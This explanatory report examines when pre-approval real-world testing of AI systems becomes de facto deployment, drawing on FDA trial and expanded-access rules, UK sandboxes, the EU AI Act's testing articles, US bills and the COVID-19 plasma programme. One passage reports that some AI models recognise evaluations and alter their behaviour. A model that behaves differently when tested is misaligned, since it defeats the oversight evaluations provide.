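# When pre-approval real-world testing of AI models becomes de facto deployment

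## What is real-world testing before approval, and when has it become deployment?

Real-world testing is the time-limited use of an unapproved product on real people, or in real settings, to learn how it performs. Deployment is the supply of a product for ordinary use, whether or not anyone is studying it. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice, because a company can supply the same AI system to the same kind of customer under either name, and a test that began with a few hundred volunteers can keep growing long after it has stopped producing much new information. A test has become de facto deployment when it has the scale, duration and purpose of ordinary supply.

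The distinction between testing and deployment matters most where a regulator can keep a product off the market, because a developer can then release an unapproved product by calling the release a test.

### Tests first, then permission

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking some further step, such as releasing it, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. Mandatory testing does not meet this definition if the regulator cannot block the next step. For example, a 2023 US executive order required developers of certain powerful AI models to report test results to the government, but did not make release depend on those results. Licensing without testing does not meet the definition either.

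A company that needs approval has reason to run more tests than it otherwise would, and to run them the way the regulator wants. That reason weakens once the company has approval. Carpenter and Ezell, who doubt that the approval regime would carry over easily to AI, cite a study of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies after approval.

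*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of AI, retells the disaster that led to a government veto over new drugs in the United States. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company shipped a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep infections. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether the liquid was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic compound used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug, and in 1962 it added a requirement for clinical trials of effectiveness.

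The modern sequence starts with a plan. Before giving a new drug to people, a company sends the FDA its animal data and its study protocol, and the agency has 30 days to review them and can put the trial on hold. Three phases follow, for which the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives typical figures:

| Phase | People | Length | Main question | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
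| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | What dose can the body tolerate? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Does it seem to work, and with what side effects? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Does it benefit a specific group of patients? | About 25–30% |

The company applies for permission to sell the drug only after Phase 3. Phase 4, with several thousand people, comes after approval. Multiplying the shares of drugs that pass each of the first three phases shows that about six or seven in every hundred that enter Phase 1 make it through Phase 3. So a drug is tested on more people only as the evidence for it grows.

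An ordinary clinical trial is an exception to the ban on unapproved drugs. *Investigational New Drug Application*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), lets a company ship a drug that is still under study in order to investigate it. The company may not promote the drug as safe or effective, distribute it commercially, test market it, or unduly prolong a trial once the data seem good enough to support an application for approval. One stated aim of these limits, which long predate AI chatbots, is "to preclude commercialization of the drug before it is approved".

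### Why regulators allow use before approval

One reason for real-world testing is that laboratory tests miss how people use a product. Animal studies of a drug can't replace testing in humans, and the less common side effects may not appear until Phase 3. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) reports that earlier medical evaluations of language models mostly used formal questions. In its own study, university students and staff asked the models about their own health concerns. Everyday questions are vaguer and messier than exam questions, and a model that does well on exam questions may do badly on everyday ones.

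The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, a survey of testing schemes for AI, describes two ways that laboratory tests can fail to predict how a model performs in use. The conditions of use may not match the examples the model learned from, or the model may pass its developer's internal tests and then perform worse outside. The International AI Safety Report also found that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly, according to a press release that AAP published as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Drugs do not have this problem, and more laboratory testing of such models may not help much unless the test conditions become much more like real use.

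The other reason is that some people cannot wait. US drug rules count a disease as immediately life-threatening if death is reasonably likely within months, or if the patient is likely to die early without prompt treatment. A single Phase 3 trial takes one to four years, so its evidence would come too late for a patient with six months to live.

The first of these two reasons calls for a study with careful records, while the second calls for treatment, with records as a by-product. Three older regimes have had to deal with one or the other.

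The FDA's expanded access pathway lets seriously ill patients who have no comparable alternative receive investigational products without joining a clinical trial. It still requires the FDA's permission, review by an ethics board and the patient's informed consent.

Under right-to-try laws, a company may provide a drug that has completed Phase 1 to a patient who has a life-threatening disease, has run out of approved treatments, and cannot join a trial. These laws require less oversight than expanded access does, because neither the FDA nor an ethics board has to review the individual request (FDA, *Right to Try*).

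A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which firms test new products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its plan for one in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015). The FCA can give a firm a restricted licence, waive some of its own rules, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action over the test, though the firm stays liable to its customers.

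### Eight signs that a test has become a deployment

The eight signs below are a working tool for comparing cases. No court or regulator applies the list, and laws that define testing, such as the EU's AI Act, draw their own lines between testing and deployment. Most of the signs come from conditions that the older regimes place on tests. An outsider can usually check the signs without knowing the company's intentions.

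The number of people involved is the most visible sign that a test has become deployment, and probably the easiest to misread. Suppose a product seriously harms one user in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people would have only about a 26% chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of showing even one case. Looking for rare harms is therefore a legitimate reason to run a large test, including for AI companies. It matters more whether someone chose the number in advance to answer a question, and then stopped there. Clinical researchers set the number before a trial begins. The FCA can write a cap on customers into a firm's licence and lift it after a successful test, according to its *Regulatory Sandbox explainer video transcript*.

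Duration and renewals also help distinguish testing from deployment. Firms in the British sandbox normally test for around six months, according to the FCA, while the Future of Privacy Forum found test periods from three months to two years across sandboxes in general. A test may need renewing because some effects take time to appear and recruitment often takes longer. But each extension should address a question that the previous period left open, and a third or fourth extension without such a question looks like supplying the model rather than testing it.

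Then there is the matter of who may join. A trial has selection criteria, and expanded access has a medical threshold. A sign-up page has neither. (Criteria can also be too tight: a company that tests only on its easiest customers will learn little about the rest.)

Charging users matters because revenue gives a company a reason to continue a test other than learning from it. In the US, a drug company needs the FDA's written permission to charge for an investigational drug and may recover only the direct costs of making it available, which exclude research. The rule for medical devices, in the eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions*, allows the price to cover research and development too, but nothing above cost. Even the federal right-to-try statute, the U.S. Code's *Investigational drugs for use by eligible patients*, which lifts most of the drug-testing rules, keeps the cap on charges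 and the ban on promotion.

It is harder to observe whether the main purpose is use or learning, though paperwork helps. A study has a written question, a plan for collecting data and a person whose job is to analyse them. Expanded access to unapproved drugs is openly meant for use. An FDA lawyer's slides in the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Expanded Access* (2026) describe its primary intent as "clearly treatment, not research". Judged by purpose alone, one dying patient on an unapproved drug is closer to deployment than 3,000 people in a Phase 3 trial. But treating one patient who has no alternative, with no profit for the company, is still far from ordinary supply, so the signs should not be added up like a score.

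A comparison group is a set of people who do not get the product, against whom its effects can be measured. Without one, researchers may learn very little about those effects, even from large amounts of data. If a third of the people who use a debt-advice product clear their arrears within a year, that could be a good or bad result, depending on how many would have cleared them anyway.

Real-world tests differ in whether the system's outputs can be undone. The FCA's 2015 paper gives the example of an automated investment adviser open to a limited number of consumers. A human adviser would review each piece of advice after the system issued it but before any transaction went through. The firm could learn how its algorithm compares with human judgement, and a bad recommendation would cost the customer nothing. Without the reviewer, each error made by the same software would affect a customer.

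The last sign is whether approval can still be refused when the test ends. It deserves the most weight because a test that cannot fail has no bearing on approval. Under device law, a company must promptly end its study of a high-risk device if the data indicate that approval cannot be justified. For an AI product, the signs that refusal is still possible are a decision date, a named decision-maker and a written threshold. The effect of a refusal on users also matters, because a regulator may keep every legal power to stop a product and still find that too many people now depend on it.

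### One product at two dates

In a hypothetical case, a company builds an AI agent that reads the bank statements of people in debt, works out what they can afford and negotiates repayment plans with their creditors. In March 2027 a financial regulator allows a pilot, with a debt charity as partner. In September 2029 the company's website still has the word "pilot" at the top.

| Sign | March 2027 | September 2029 |
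|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 400 | 600,000 |
| Duration and renewals | Six months, with an end date | Thirty months, four renewals, a fifth requested |
| Who may join | People on the charity's waiting list with debts under £10,000 | Any adult with a bank account |
| Whether users pay | No | £9 a month |
| Use or learning | To find out whether people keep up the agent's plans | To supply debt advice; the last analysis is 18 months old |
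| Comparison group | 400 others on the same list, who get a human adviser as usual | None |
| Whether outputs can be undone | An adviser approves each plan before creditors see it | The agent agrees binding plans by itself |
| Whether the answer can be "no" | Yes: there is a written threshold, and users can go back to the charity | In law yes, but the charity has closed its helpline |

The 2027 version is a test by every sign on the list, but by 2029 it has become a deployment, even though it is still labelled a test. It then earns £5.4 million a month, and refusing approval would leave 600,000 people partway through agreements that nobody else is ready to manage.

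It is hard to say when the test became deployment, and real cases will probably be just as hard to judge. The first renewal was sensible, because too few plans had run long enough to judge. At the second, in March 2028, the charity asked to give everyone the agent, since it seemed unfair to keep people waiting for an adviser when a machine was available. Six months later the company withdrew the human reviewers, who had been changing about one plan in 200. Open sign-up began in 2029, along with the fee, which was meant to cover running costs. Each step had a decent argument behind it, but the result was scope creep, the growth of a test beyond the people, uses or period the regulator allowed.

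Removing the comparison group was probably the worst of these steps, though it looked the kindest. The regulator could have ordered the company to bring back the reviewers or drop the fee at any time. But without a comparison group, another two years of records from hundreds of thousands of users could not show whether the agent left people better off than a human adviser would have.

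## What do AI laws and bills count as testing rather than release?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out in detail when a real-world test of an AI system does not count as a release. The United States has no general law requiring approval before AI models are released, though several bills would create one.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of July 2026, changed the AI Act's rules on testing. The law firm Osborne Clarke marked the changes in the Act's text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

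### What counts as a release in the EU

Most of the Act's duties begin when a company places an AI system or model on the market or puts a system into service. A company places a system or model on the market by first supplying it in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system to an organisation for first use, or starts using it itself, for the intended purpose. A free beta can therefore count as a release, and so can a system used only inside the company that built it.

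Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, development and testing that take place before an AI system is placed on the market or put into service, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company can test a recruitment tool on invented CVs without any duties under the Act, but the Act applies once the company tests the tool on real applicants.

Article 3(57) covers temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Such a test does not count as a release "provided that all the conditions laid down in Article 57 or 60 are fulfilled". Article 57 deals with regulatory sandboxes, and Article 60 with tests outside them.

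The definition includes a purpose as well as a list of conditions. A pilot that a company runs only to earn money or win customers would not count as testing even if it met every condition, though an authority might find the company's purpose hard to prove.

### The conditions in Article 60

Article 60 covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and border control. It can also be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. Section A of that annex includes the laws on medical devices, and Section B includes those on cars and aircraft.

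Article 60 has eleven conditions. Article 60a, which the EU added in 2026 for the products in Section B, reuses seven of them.

| Point | What Article 60(4) requires | Does Article 60a keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| a | A test plan, which the company sends to the market surveillance authority of the country where it will test | Replaced by a plan that the company and the authority agree |
| b | That authority's approval; silence for 30 days counts as approval unless national law rules this out | Replaced by the agreed plan |
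| c | Registration of the test under a single EU-wide number | No |
| d | A company, or its legal representative, based in the EU | Yes |
| e | Legal safeguards for any data that leave the EU | Yes |
| f | No more time than the test needs, and at most six months, with a possible extension of six | Yes |
| g | Protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability | Yes |
| h | Full information for any organisation that uses the system in the test, and an agreement on who does what | Yes |
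| i | Informed consent from the people in the test, with an exception for some police tests | Yes |
| j | Oversight by qualified people with the authority to do the job | Yes |
| k | Outputs that people can effectively reverse and disregard | No |

The plan has to describe the test's objectives, methods, location and duration, the population it will cover, and how the company will monitor it. Someone reviewing the test later can compare the plan with what the company did, which makes scope creep easier to detect.

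The rule that silence counts as approval gives less protection than it seems to. The FDA has the same 30 days to object to a drug trial, but it is an established agency with the staff to do so. Several EU countries were late setting up their AI authorities, which the EU gave as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. An authority with too few staff could approve a test simply by missing the deadline, without anyone having read the plan.

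Reversibility is also hard to judge, because an output can be reversible on paper but not in practice. A recruiter can ignore a tool's ranking of 300 applicants. But if the recruiter interviews only the top ten and fills the job that week, the applicant ranked eleventh has lost the chance of an interview. The word "effectively" should probably exclude this case. A careful authority would ask who checks the rankings and how soon.

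Article 60 also lets participants leave the test at any time without giving a reason. The company must report any serious incident it finds and reduce the risk immediately. If it doesn't reduce the risk, it must suspend or end the test. It must have a procedure for recalling the system, and it is liable for damage under ordinary law. Each country must give its authority the power to inspect without warning.

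Of the eight signs that a test has become a deployment, Article 60 is strict about duration and fairly strict about purpose and reversibility. It does not cap the number of participants, limit what the company may charge, or require a comparison group. A paid test on every consenting job applicant in a large country could therefore count as testing for a year.

A bigger gap is that no regulator has to rule on the test results before release. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the company itself assesses whether its system meets the Act's requirements. Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need an outside assessor. So the maker of a recruitment tool needs an authority's permission to test it but not to release it. This part of the Act is therefore not approval regulation, although an authority can still take action after the release.

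### When a condition lapses

Suppose a company starts a six-month test of its recruitment tool with three employers in February 2028, when the high-risk rules will apply. In August the employers want to keep using the tool, but the company forgets to notify the authority of an extension. The test no longer meets all the conditions, so Article 3(57) no longer covers it.

The ordinary definitions then apply, even if no official has declared the test over. The company is supplying a system to employers in the course of business, which counts as placing it on the market. It must therefore meet every duty that comes with a high-risk release, including an assessment it has not yet done.

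That makes the rule strong in principle, because a company cannot keep the legal benefits of a test just by calling it a test. But the wording leaves unclear whether a company that breaks a condition in month seven also loses protection for the first six months. And because a test must meet all the conditions, the rule treats registering late the same as omitting a safety check. Authorities will probably ask companies to fix small faults rather than treat each one as an illegal release, and companies may come to rely on that.

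Article 60 lets a company extend a test once, by six months, without a new approval. The company only has to notify the authority beforehand and explain why it needs more time. If Article 60 had applied to the hypothetical debt-advice pilot, the company would have had to end the pilot or release the product after twelve months, not thirty.

It could also have tried to start a new test. Nothing in Article 60 prevents a company from submitting a new plan for a revised version of its system, or from running tests in several countries at once. Each new plan needs approval, and the authority could refuse one that merely continues the old test. But if the authority did not respond within 30 days, the plan would be approved by default. Companies update AI products so often that they would usually have a new version to test.

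### What the 2026 amendments added

Before the amendments, Article 60 covered only the uses in Annex III. It now also covers products, such as medical devices, that fall under the laws in Section A of Annex I. A maker of diagnostic software can therefore test under Article 60, but the existing EU and national rules on testing such products still apply.

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B. The amendments also moved machinery into this section. The new *Article 60a* lets each country decide whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in Section B products. A country that allows them must adopt a framework for the tests and notify the European Commission before putting it into effect. The rules for the product itself still apply, except where they would prevent the test.

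The agreed plan improves on approval by silence, because an authority cannot agree to a plan by failing to answer. Dropping the reversibility condition is understandable, because nobody can undo a car's hard braking on a motorway. But without it, people outside the test, such as the driver behind, depend much more on the other safeguards, and each country will write its own detailed requirements for those.

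The drafters also did not add Article 60a to Article 3(57), which still exempts a test from counting as a release only if it meets the conditions of Article 57 or 60. On a literal reading, a test of an AI braking system under Article 60a therefore has no explicit exemption. This may matter little in practice, because the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to cars. Article 60a also adopts the paragraph of Article 60 that places testing before release, so a court would probably treat the test as testing rather than release.

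In sandboxes, the company and the authority agree on a sandbox plan, which must now include the plan for any real-world test. This saves the company a second procedure but leaves the time limit uncertain, because the six-month limit in Article 60 is for tests outside sandboxes. Article 58 allows a period in the sandbox that suits "the complexity and scale of the project" and lets the authority extend it. No maximum applies, so a long test is more likely to turn into ordinary supply inside a sandbox than outside one.

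A sandbox brings closer supervision. The authority can suspend a test, temporarily or permanently, if a significant risk cannot be reduced. In return, a company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to others. Every EU country must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline.

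### What test status is worth before the high-risk rules apply

The articles on testing took effect on 2 August 2026, before the duties they exempt companies from. Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

Until then, a company can sell a recruitment tool in the EU without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, though the Act's other rules and other laws, such as data protection law, still apply. A test under Article 60 would give the company very little that it could not get by releasing the product, and the company would need a plan and an approval and would have to meet a deadline. It is also unclear which systems need Article 60 in the meantime, because the EU also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

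The transitional rule in Article 111(2) makes testing even less attractive. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt from them until their design changes significantly. According to the amending regulation's preamble, lawfully selling one unit exempts later units of the same type and model.

Take two companies with similar recruitment tools. The first sells its tool to one employer in November 2027. The second spends that autumn on a careful test under Article 60, which by definition is not a release, and starts selling in March 2028. The second company has to meet all the high-risk requirements from its first sale. The first can go on selling to new customers without meeting them, as long as it leaves the design alone. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

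The exemption may not last long for AI products, since replacing the model inside a tool would probably change its design significantly. Even so, for the next year companies have an incentive under the law to release early rather than test first. De facto deployment presented as testing is unlikely to be common among Annex III systems until December 2027, because companies don't need to call a release a test.

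### Do these articles cover general-purpose models?

The EU AI Act distinguishes between a general-purpose model and an AI system built on one, such as a chatbot. Articles 3(57), 57 and 60 all concern AI systems, so a company that wants to try out a new model on the public cannot use them to have the trial count as testing rather than release.

The ordinary definition of placing on the market covers models, including those supplied free of charge. A company that opens a new model to European users as a "preview" has very likely placed it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It is less clear whether giving a few outside companies access counts as placing a model on the market. A bank that uses a preview in its daily work looks like a customer, but a security firm that the developer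 pays to attack the model does not.

Placing a model on the market does not require an authority's approval, either, even for the most capable models, which may pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

The chatbot built on the model is an AI system, so the testing articles can apply to it. If its intended use is high-risk, the company can test it under Article 60. The amendments also allow the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI, to set up its own sandbox for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This sandbox could eventually cover the best-known chatbots, but the AI Office does not have to create it, and small and medium-sized companies would have priority.

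### US bills and the event that triggers review

In the US, federal review of new models rests on an executive order and improvised practice. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in mid-2026, created a voluntary review before release. That August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) argued that a rigorous and predictable process requires a statute.

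The government has intervened more than the word "voluntary" suggests. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Four members of Congress then asked the department for its legal authority and technical evaluations, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Congressman Liccardo, 2026).

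OpenAI had planned an open launch for its model GPT-5.6, but the government asked it to begin with a preview limited to a small group of trusted partners. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, sees this as making government approval of public releases a formal practice. However, OpenAI was already supplying the model to partners through the preview while it waited for permission to launch broadly.

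Congress has considered several ways to replace this practice with law. They differ most in the event that starts a review.

| Proposal | Event that triggers review or action | What the government could do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Release | Block certain unsafe models | Talks stalled in September |
| Great American AI Act (House) | Deployment, inside or outside the company | Fine developers that break the rules | Discussion draft from June |
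| FRONTIER Act (House) | The July text covers "development and deployment" | Block dangerous models, in the revised version | Revised by one of its original backers |
| SAFE AI Act (House) | Deployment, inside or outside the company | Test models itself and block releases | New discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (Senate) | Release | Refuse a licence | New bill |
| "Kill switch" bill (House) | An emergency | Order a company to shut a model down | Announced in July |

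The Senate draft came from talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let them challenge a blocked release in federal court. Reuters (2026) reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* that the commerce secretary could also have asked for proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election.

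The first House proposal would require developers to publish safety information rather than seek permission to deploy. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a requirement for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. The framework would cover both internal and external deployment, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. Developers would also have to publish a safety report before deploying a new frontier model, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains. The report could warn customers but wouldn't stop the deployment. In July, the same main sponsors introduced the original FRONTIER Act, which included model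 cards (public descriptions of each model), audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

By December the proposals had become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills for the most advanced models: MONITOR, SAFE and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only MONITOR would require a licence before release, which makes it the closest to drug approval. MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the testing to independent organisations, while SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies.

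Making release the trigger for review, as MONITOR and the Senate draft do, allows the most "testing" to go unreviewed. A company could run thousands of copies of a new model throughout its own business without releasing it to anyone. The definition of release would determine whether the company could also offer a preview to 500 corporate customers. If release means general availability, it could charge those customers for months before it needed a licence. A sensible definition would cover any supply to outside users, paid or free, as the EU's does, and then list the tests that are exempt.

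SAFE would close most of this gap, because evaluators would test a model before internal deployment too, and any preview for partners would come after that. The law would still have to specify when studying a model inside the company becomes deployment. Engineers who evaluate a new coding model may well let it fix real bugs, and within a few weeks half the company may depend on it.

SAFE is also the only one of the three to regulate development directly. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much they put into developing them. A company could not avoid such a limit by calling its model experimental. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

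The House "kill switch" bill does not address what counts as testing or release. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That power might help if a test goes badly wrong, but it does nothing about a test that quietly expands. In mid-September, separate Senate bills from John Kennedy, Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley had no timetable for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

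None of these proposals was law in early December 2026, so a company could still legally offer a limited preview of a new model without any statutory test plan, time limit or approval. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. SAFE was the only one of the three December proposals with sponsors from both parties. The White House had meanwhile told developers of frontier models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

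## How far did FDA expanded access grow beyond the exceptional patient?

In fiscal year 2023 the FDA received 2,288 applications to treat individual patients with unapproved drugs. One programme under the same expanded access rules enrolled 105,717 patients in less than five months of 2020.

Before 1987, the FDA's rules did not mention treatment with investigational drugs, but doctors could get them informally, according to the FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2009). Some of these informal arrangements were large. The FDA reports that more than 10,000 patients in total received the first heart-selective beta-blockers and the first calcium channel blockers for a form of angina before the drugs were approved. The first formal rule, in 1987, was written for broad populations and covered other kinds of access only implicitly.

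### Three categories and four criteria

FDA slides published by the Reagan-Udall Foundation set out the three categories in use today.

| Category | Who it is for | Special rules |
|---|---|---|
| Single patient | One named patient | In an emergency the FDA can agree by phone, and the paperwork follows within 15 working days |
| Intermediate-size group | Several patients with the same disease | The company is not developing the drug for this use, or the patients cannot join its trial |
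| Treatment protocol | A large, widespread population | A controlled trial for the same use is under way, or the trials are complete and the company is actively seeking approval |

All three categories share four criteria: the disease is serious, there is no comparable treatment, the potential benefits justify the potential risks, and access does not interfere with the product's development.

Before a patient can get the drug, a doctor has to ask the company, which can refuse. If the company agrees, the doctor or the company applies to the FDA, and an ethics board reviews the plan. For a single non-emergency patient, the board's chair or another member can approve the plan without a full meeting. In an emergency, treatment can begin as soon as the FDA agrees, and the doctor tells the board within five working days. The patient, or someone acting for them, normally has to consent as well.

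The first three criteria concern the patient seeking the drug, while the fourth protects future patients, who need to know whether the drug works. It forbids access that would "interfere with the initiation, conduct, or completion of clinical investigations" that could support approval, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *115. FDA Regulations for Treatment or Emergency Uses of Investigational Drugs*.

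Expanded access usually interferes with trials by drawing away participants. A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to the drug or to a placebo (a dummy treatment) or ordinary care. A patient who can have the drug for certain has little reason to accept a one-in-two chance of it. Hospitals also have a reason to prefer expanded access, because it involves less work than a trial. Losing one patient makes almost no difference to a trial, but losing thousands can leave it short of participants.

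The special rules for treatment protocols address this only in part. They require a company to be running a trial or to have finished its trials, but a trial can formally be under way and still recruit very slowly. The FDA may also accept fairly limited evidence at the start. For an immediately life-threatening disease, it ordinarily expects data from Phase 2 or Phase 3 trials, but the text in FindLaw's *Treatment IND or treatment protocol* also allows more preliminary clinical evidence.

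### What a 99% approval rate means

The yearly counts in the FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* add up to 17,964 single-patient applications for drugs and biological products in fiscal years 2019 to 2023. The FDA allowed 17,806 of them, or 99.1%. The rate was just as high from 2010 to 2015, when the agency allowed 7,110 of 7,176.

These figures are good evidence that the FDA rarely refuses requests for unapproved drugs. They are much weaker evidence of how easy such drugs are to get, because a request normally reaches the FDA only after a company has agreed to supply the drug. *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) reports that Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies are "by far" more likely to refuse than the agency is. Lurie gave no count, but if companies turned down seven requests in ten, for example, only about 30 of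 every 100 patients whose doctors asked would get the drug, and the FDA's approval rate would still be 99%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that the FDA's review is a formality. The agency has confidential safety data from a company's trials and from other expanded access patients, and it can require changes to a treatment plan before allowing it. The FDA counts such a case as a plain approval, even if the review changed the dose or added a blood test that the doctor hadn't thought of.

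The FDA was stricter with groups. Over the same five years it allowed 313 of 350 requests for intermediate-size groups and treatment protocols, turning down about one in nine, compared with one in 114 single-patient applications. That makes sense if interference with trials depends mainly on how many patients get the drug outside them, though group requests also have to meet more conditions.

The pandemic inflated the number of applications. In fiscal 2020, the part of the FDA that handles blood products and vaccines received 6,292 emergency applications for single patients, up from 141 the year before. Most were probably for COVID-19 plasma. Without these applications, the total falls by about a third, but the approval rate is still 98.7%.

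The statistics also count requests rather than patients. A request for one patient and a request for 100,000 each add one to the total, so the total barely reflects the growth of a large programme.

### Convalescent plasma: planned for 5,000, given to 94,287

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection. It carries antibodies that may help someone who is still ill. Doctors have used it in outbreaks for more than a century, mostly without rigorous trials. *Passive Immunity Trial for Our Nation (PassITON)* (Self, Stewart and colleagues, 2021) names only one viral disease, Argentine haemorrhagic fever, for which researchers had conclusively shown that it works.

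In late March 2020, US doctors had to apply for COVID-19 convalescent plasma one patient at a time. One institution in New York City obtained 45 emergency approvals in two weeks. According to *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States* (Senefeld, Johnson and colleagues, 2021), neither these applications nor the trials, which were still starting up, could keep pace with demand. On 3 April the Mayo Clinic began enrolling patients in a national expanded access programme, with federal funding and the FDA's support. The programme had approval for 5,000 patients. Its primary objective was to provide plasma, but it would also collect safety data.

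Any US hospital or licensed doctor could join the programme through a website. Patients had to be hospitalised adults who had severe or life-threatening COVID-19, or whom a doctor judged to be at high risk of it. The programme had no exclusion criteria, so it accepted pregnant women and prisoners, whom trials often leave out.

The programme passed 5,000 patients in its first month. The Mayo Clinic worked with the FDA and the federal agency that funded the programme to raise the target. Enrolment shifted between regions as the virus moved around the country.

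| Month in 2020 | Patients enrolled | Died within 30 days of receiving plasma |
|---|---|---|
| April | 8,719 | 36.0% |
| May | 15,873 | 28.7% |
| June | 17,965 | 22.3% |
| July | 39,321 | 24.8% |
| August (to the 23rd) | 23,839 | 22.2% |

Of the 105,717 enrolled patients, 94,287 received plasma, at about 2,200 hospitals. From 23 May, looser rules let doctors give repeat doses. The organisers added some clinical questions as the programme grew, but when infections surged they shortened the forms to ask for less detail about each patient.

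Enrolment stopped on 23 August, when the FDA issued an emergency use authorisation, a temporary permission to supply an unapproved product during an emergency. Doctors could then order plasma outside the programme. The programme lasted less than five months, which is short even for a test, but it ended because wider supply had replaced it.

### What the programme could and could not show

The programme did produce useful safety data. Early in the pandemic, many doctors feared that extra antibodies might make COVID-19 worse. Senefeld and colleagues attribute 597 serious reactions to the transfusions, a rate of less than 1%. Learning most of this did not require 94,000 patients. If a reaction affects one patient in 1,000, a group of 5,000 has a better than 99% chance of including at least one case.

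The death rates are much harder to use because the programme had no comparison group. Overall, 25.2% of the patients who received plasma died within 30 days, ranging from 7.5% of those who had needed no breathing support beforehand to 48.9% of those on ventilators. The rate also fell by 14 percentage points between April and August. All of these patients had received plasma, so other things were clearly changing, such as how ill the patients were and what other treatment they got. Any of these changes could hide an effect of plasma or be mistaken for one.

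The researchers partly worked around this by measuring antibody levels in leftover samples of the plasma given to 3,082 patients. The death rate was 22.3% with high-antibody plasma, 27.4% with medium and 29.6% with low. Nobody knew the levels when the patients were treated, so doctors could not have steered the best plasma to the healthiest patients. That makes the result more persuasive than most comparisons without randomisation. But every patient received plasma, so the same pattern could appear if high-antibody plasma helped or if low-antibody plasma did harm.

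The FDA based the authorisation on these results and two small randomised trials that had stopped early. It also called for more randomised trials, and the next results were mostly discouraging. PLACID, with 464 hospital patients in India, found no benefit, although fewer than a third of its plasma units had a good level of working antibodies. PlasmAR, a placebo-controlled trial with 335 hospital patients in Argentina, also found no benefit. A third trial, also in Argentina, gave 160 older people plasma or a placebo within three days of their first symptoms, before they needed hospital. Severe breathing problems developed in 16% of those who got plasma and 31% of those who got the placebo.

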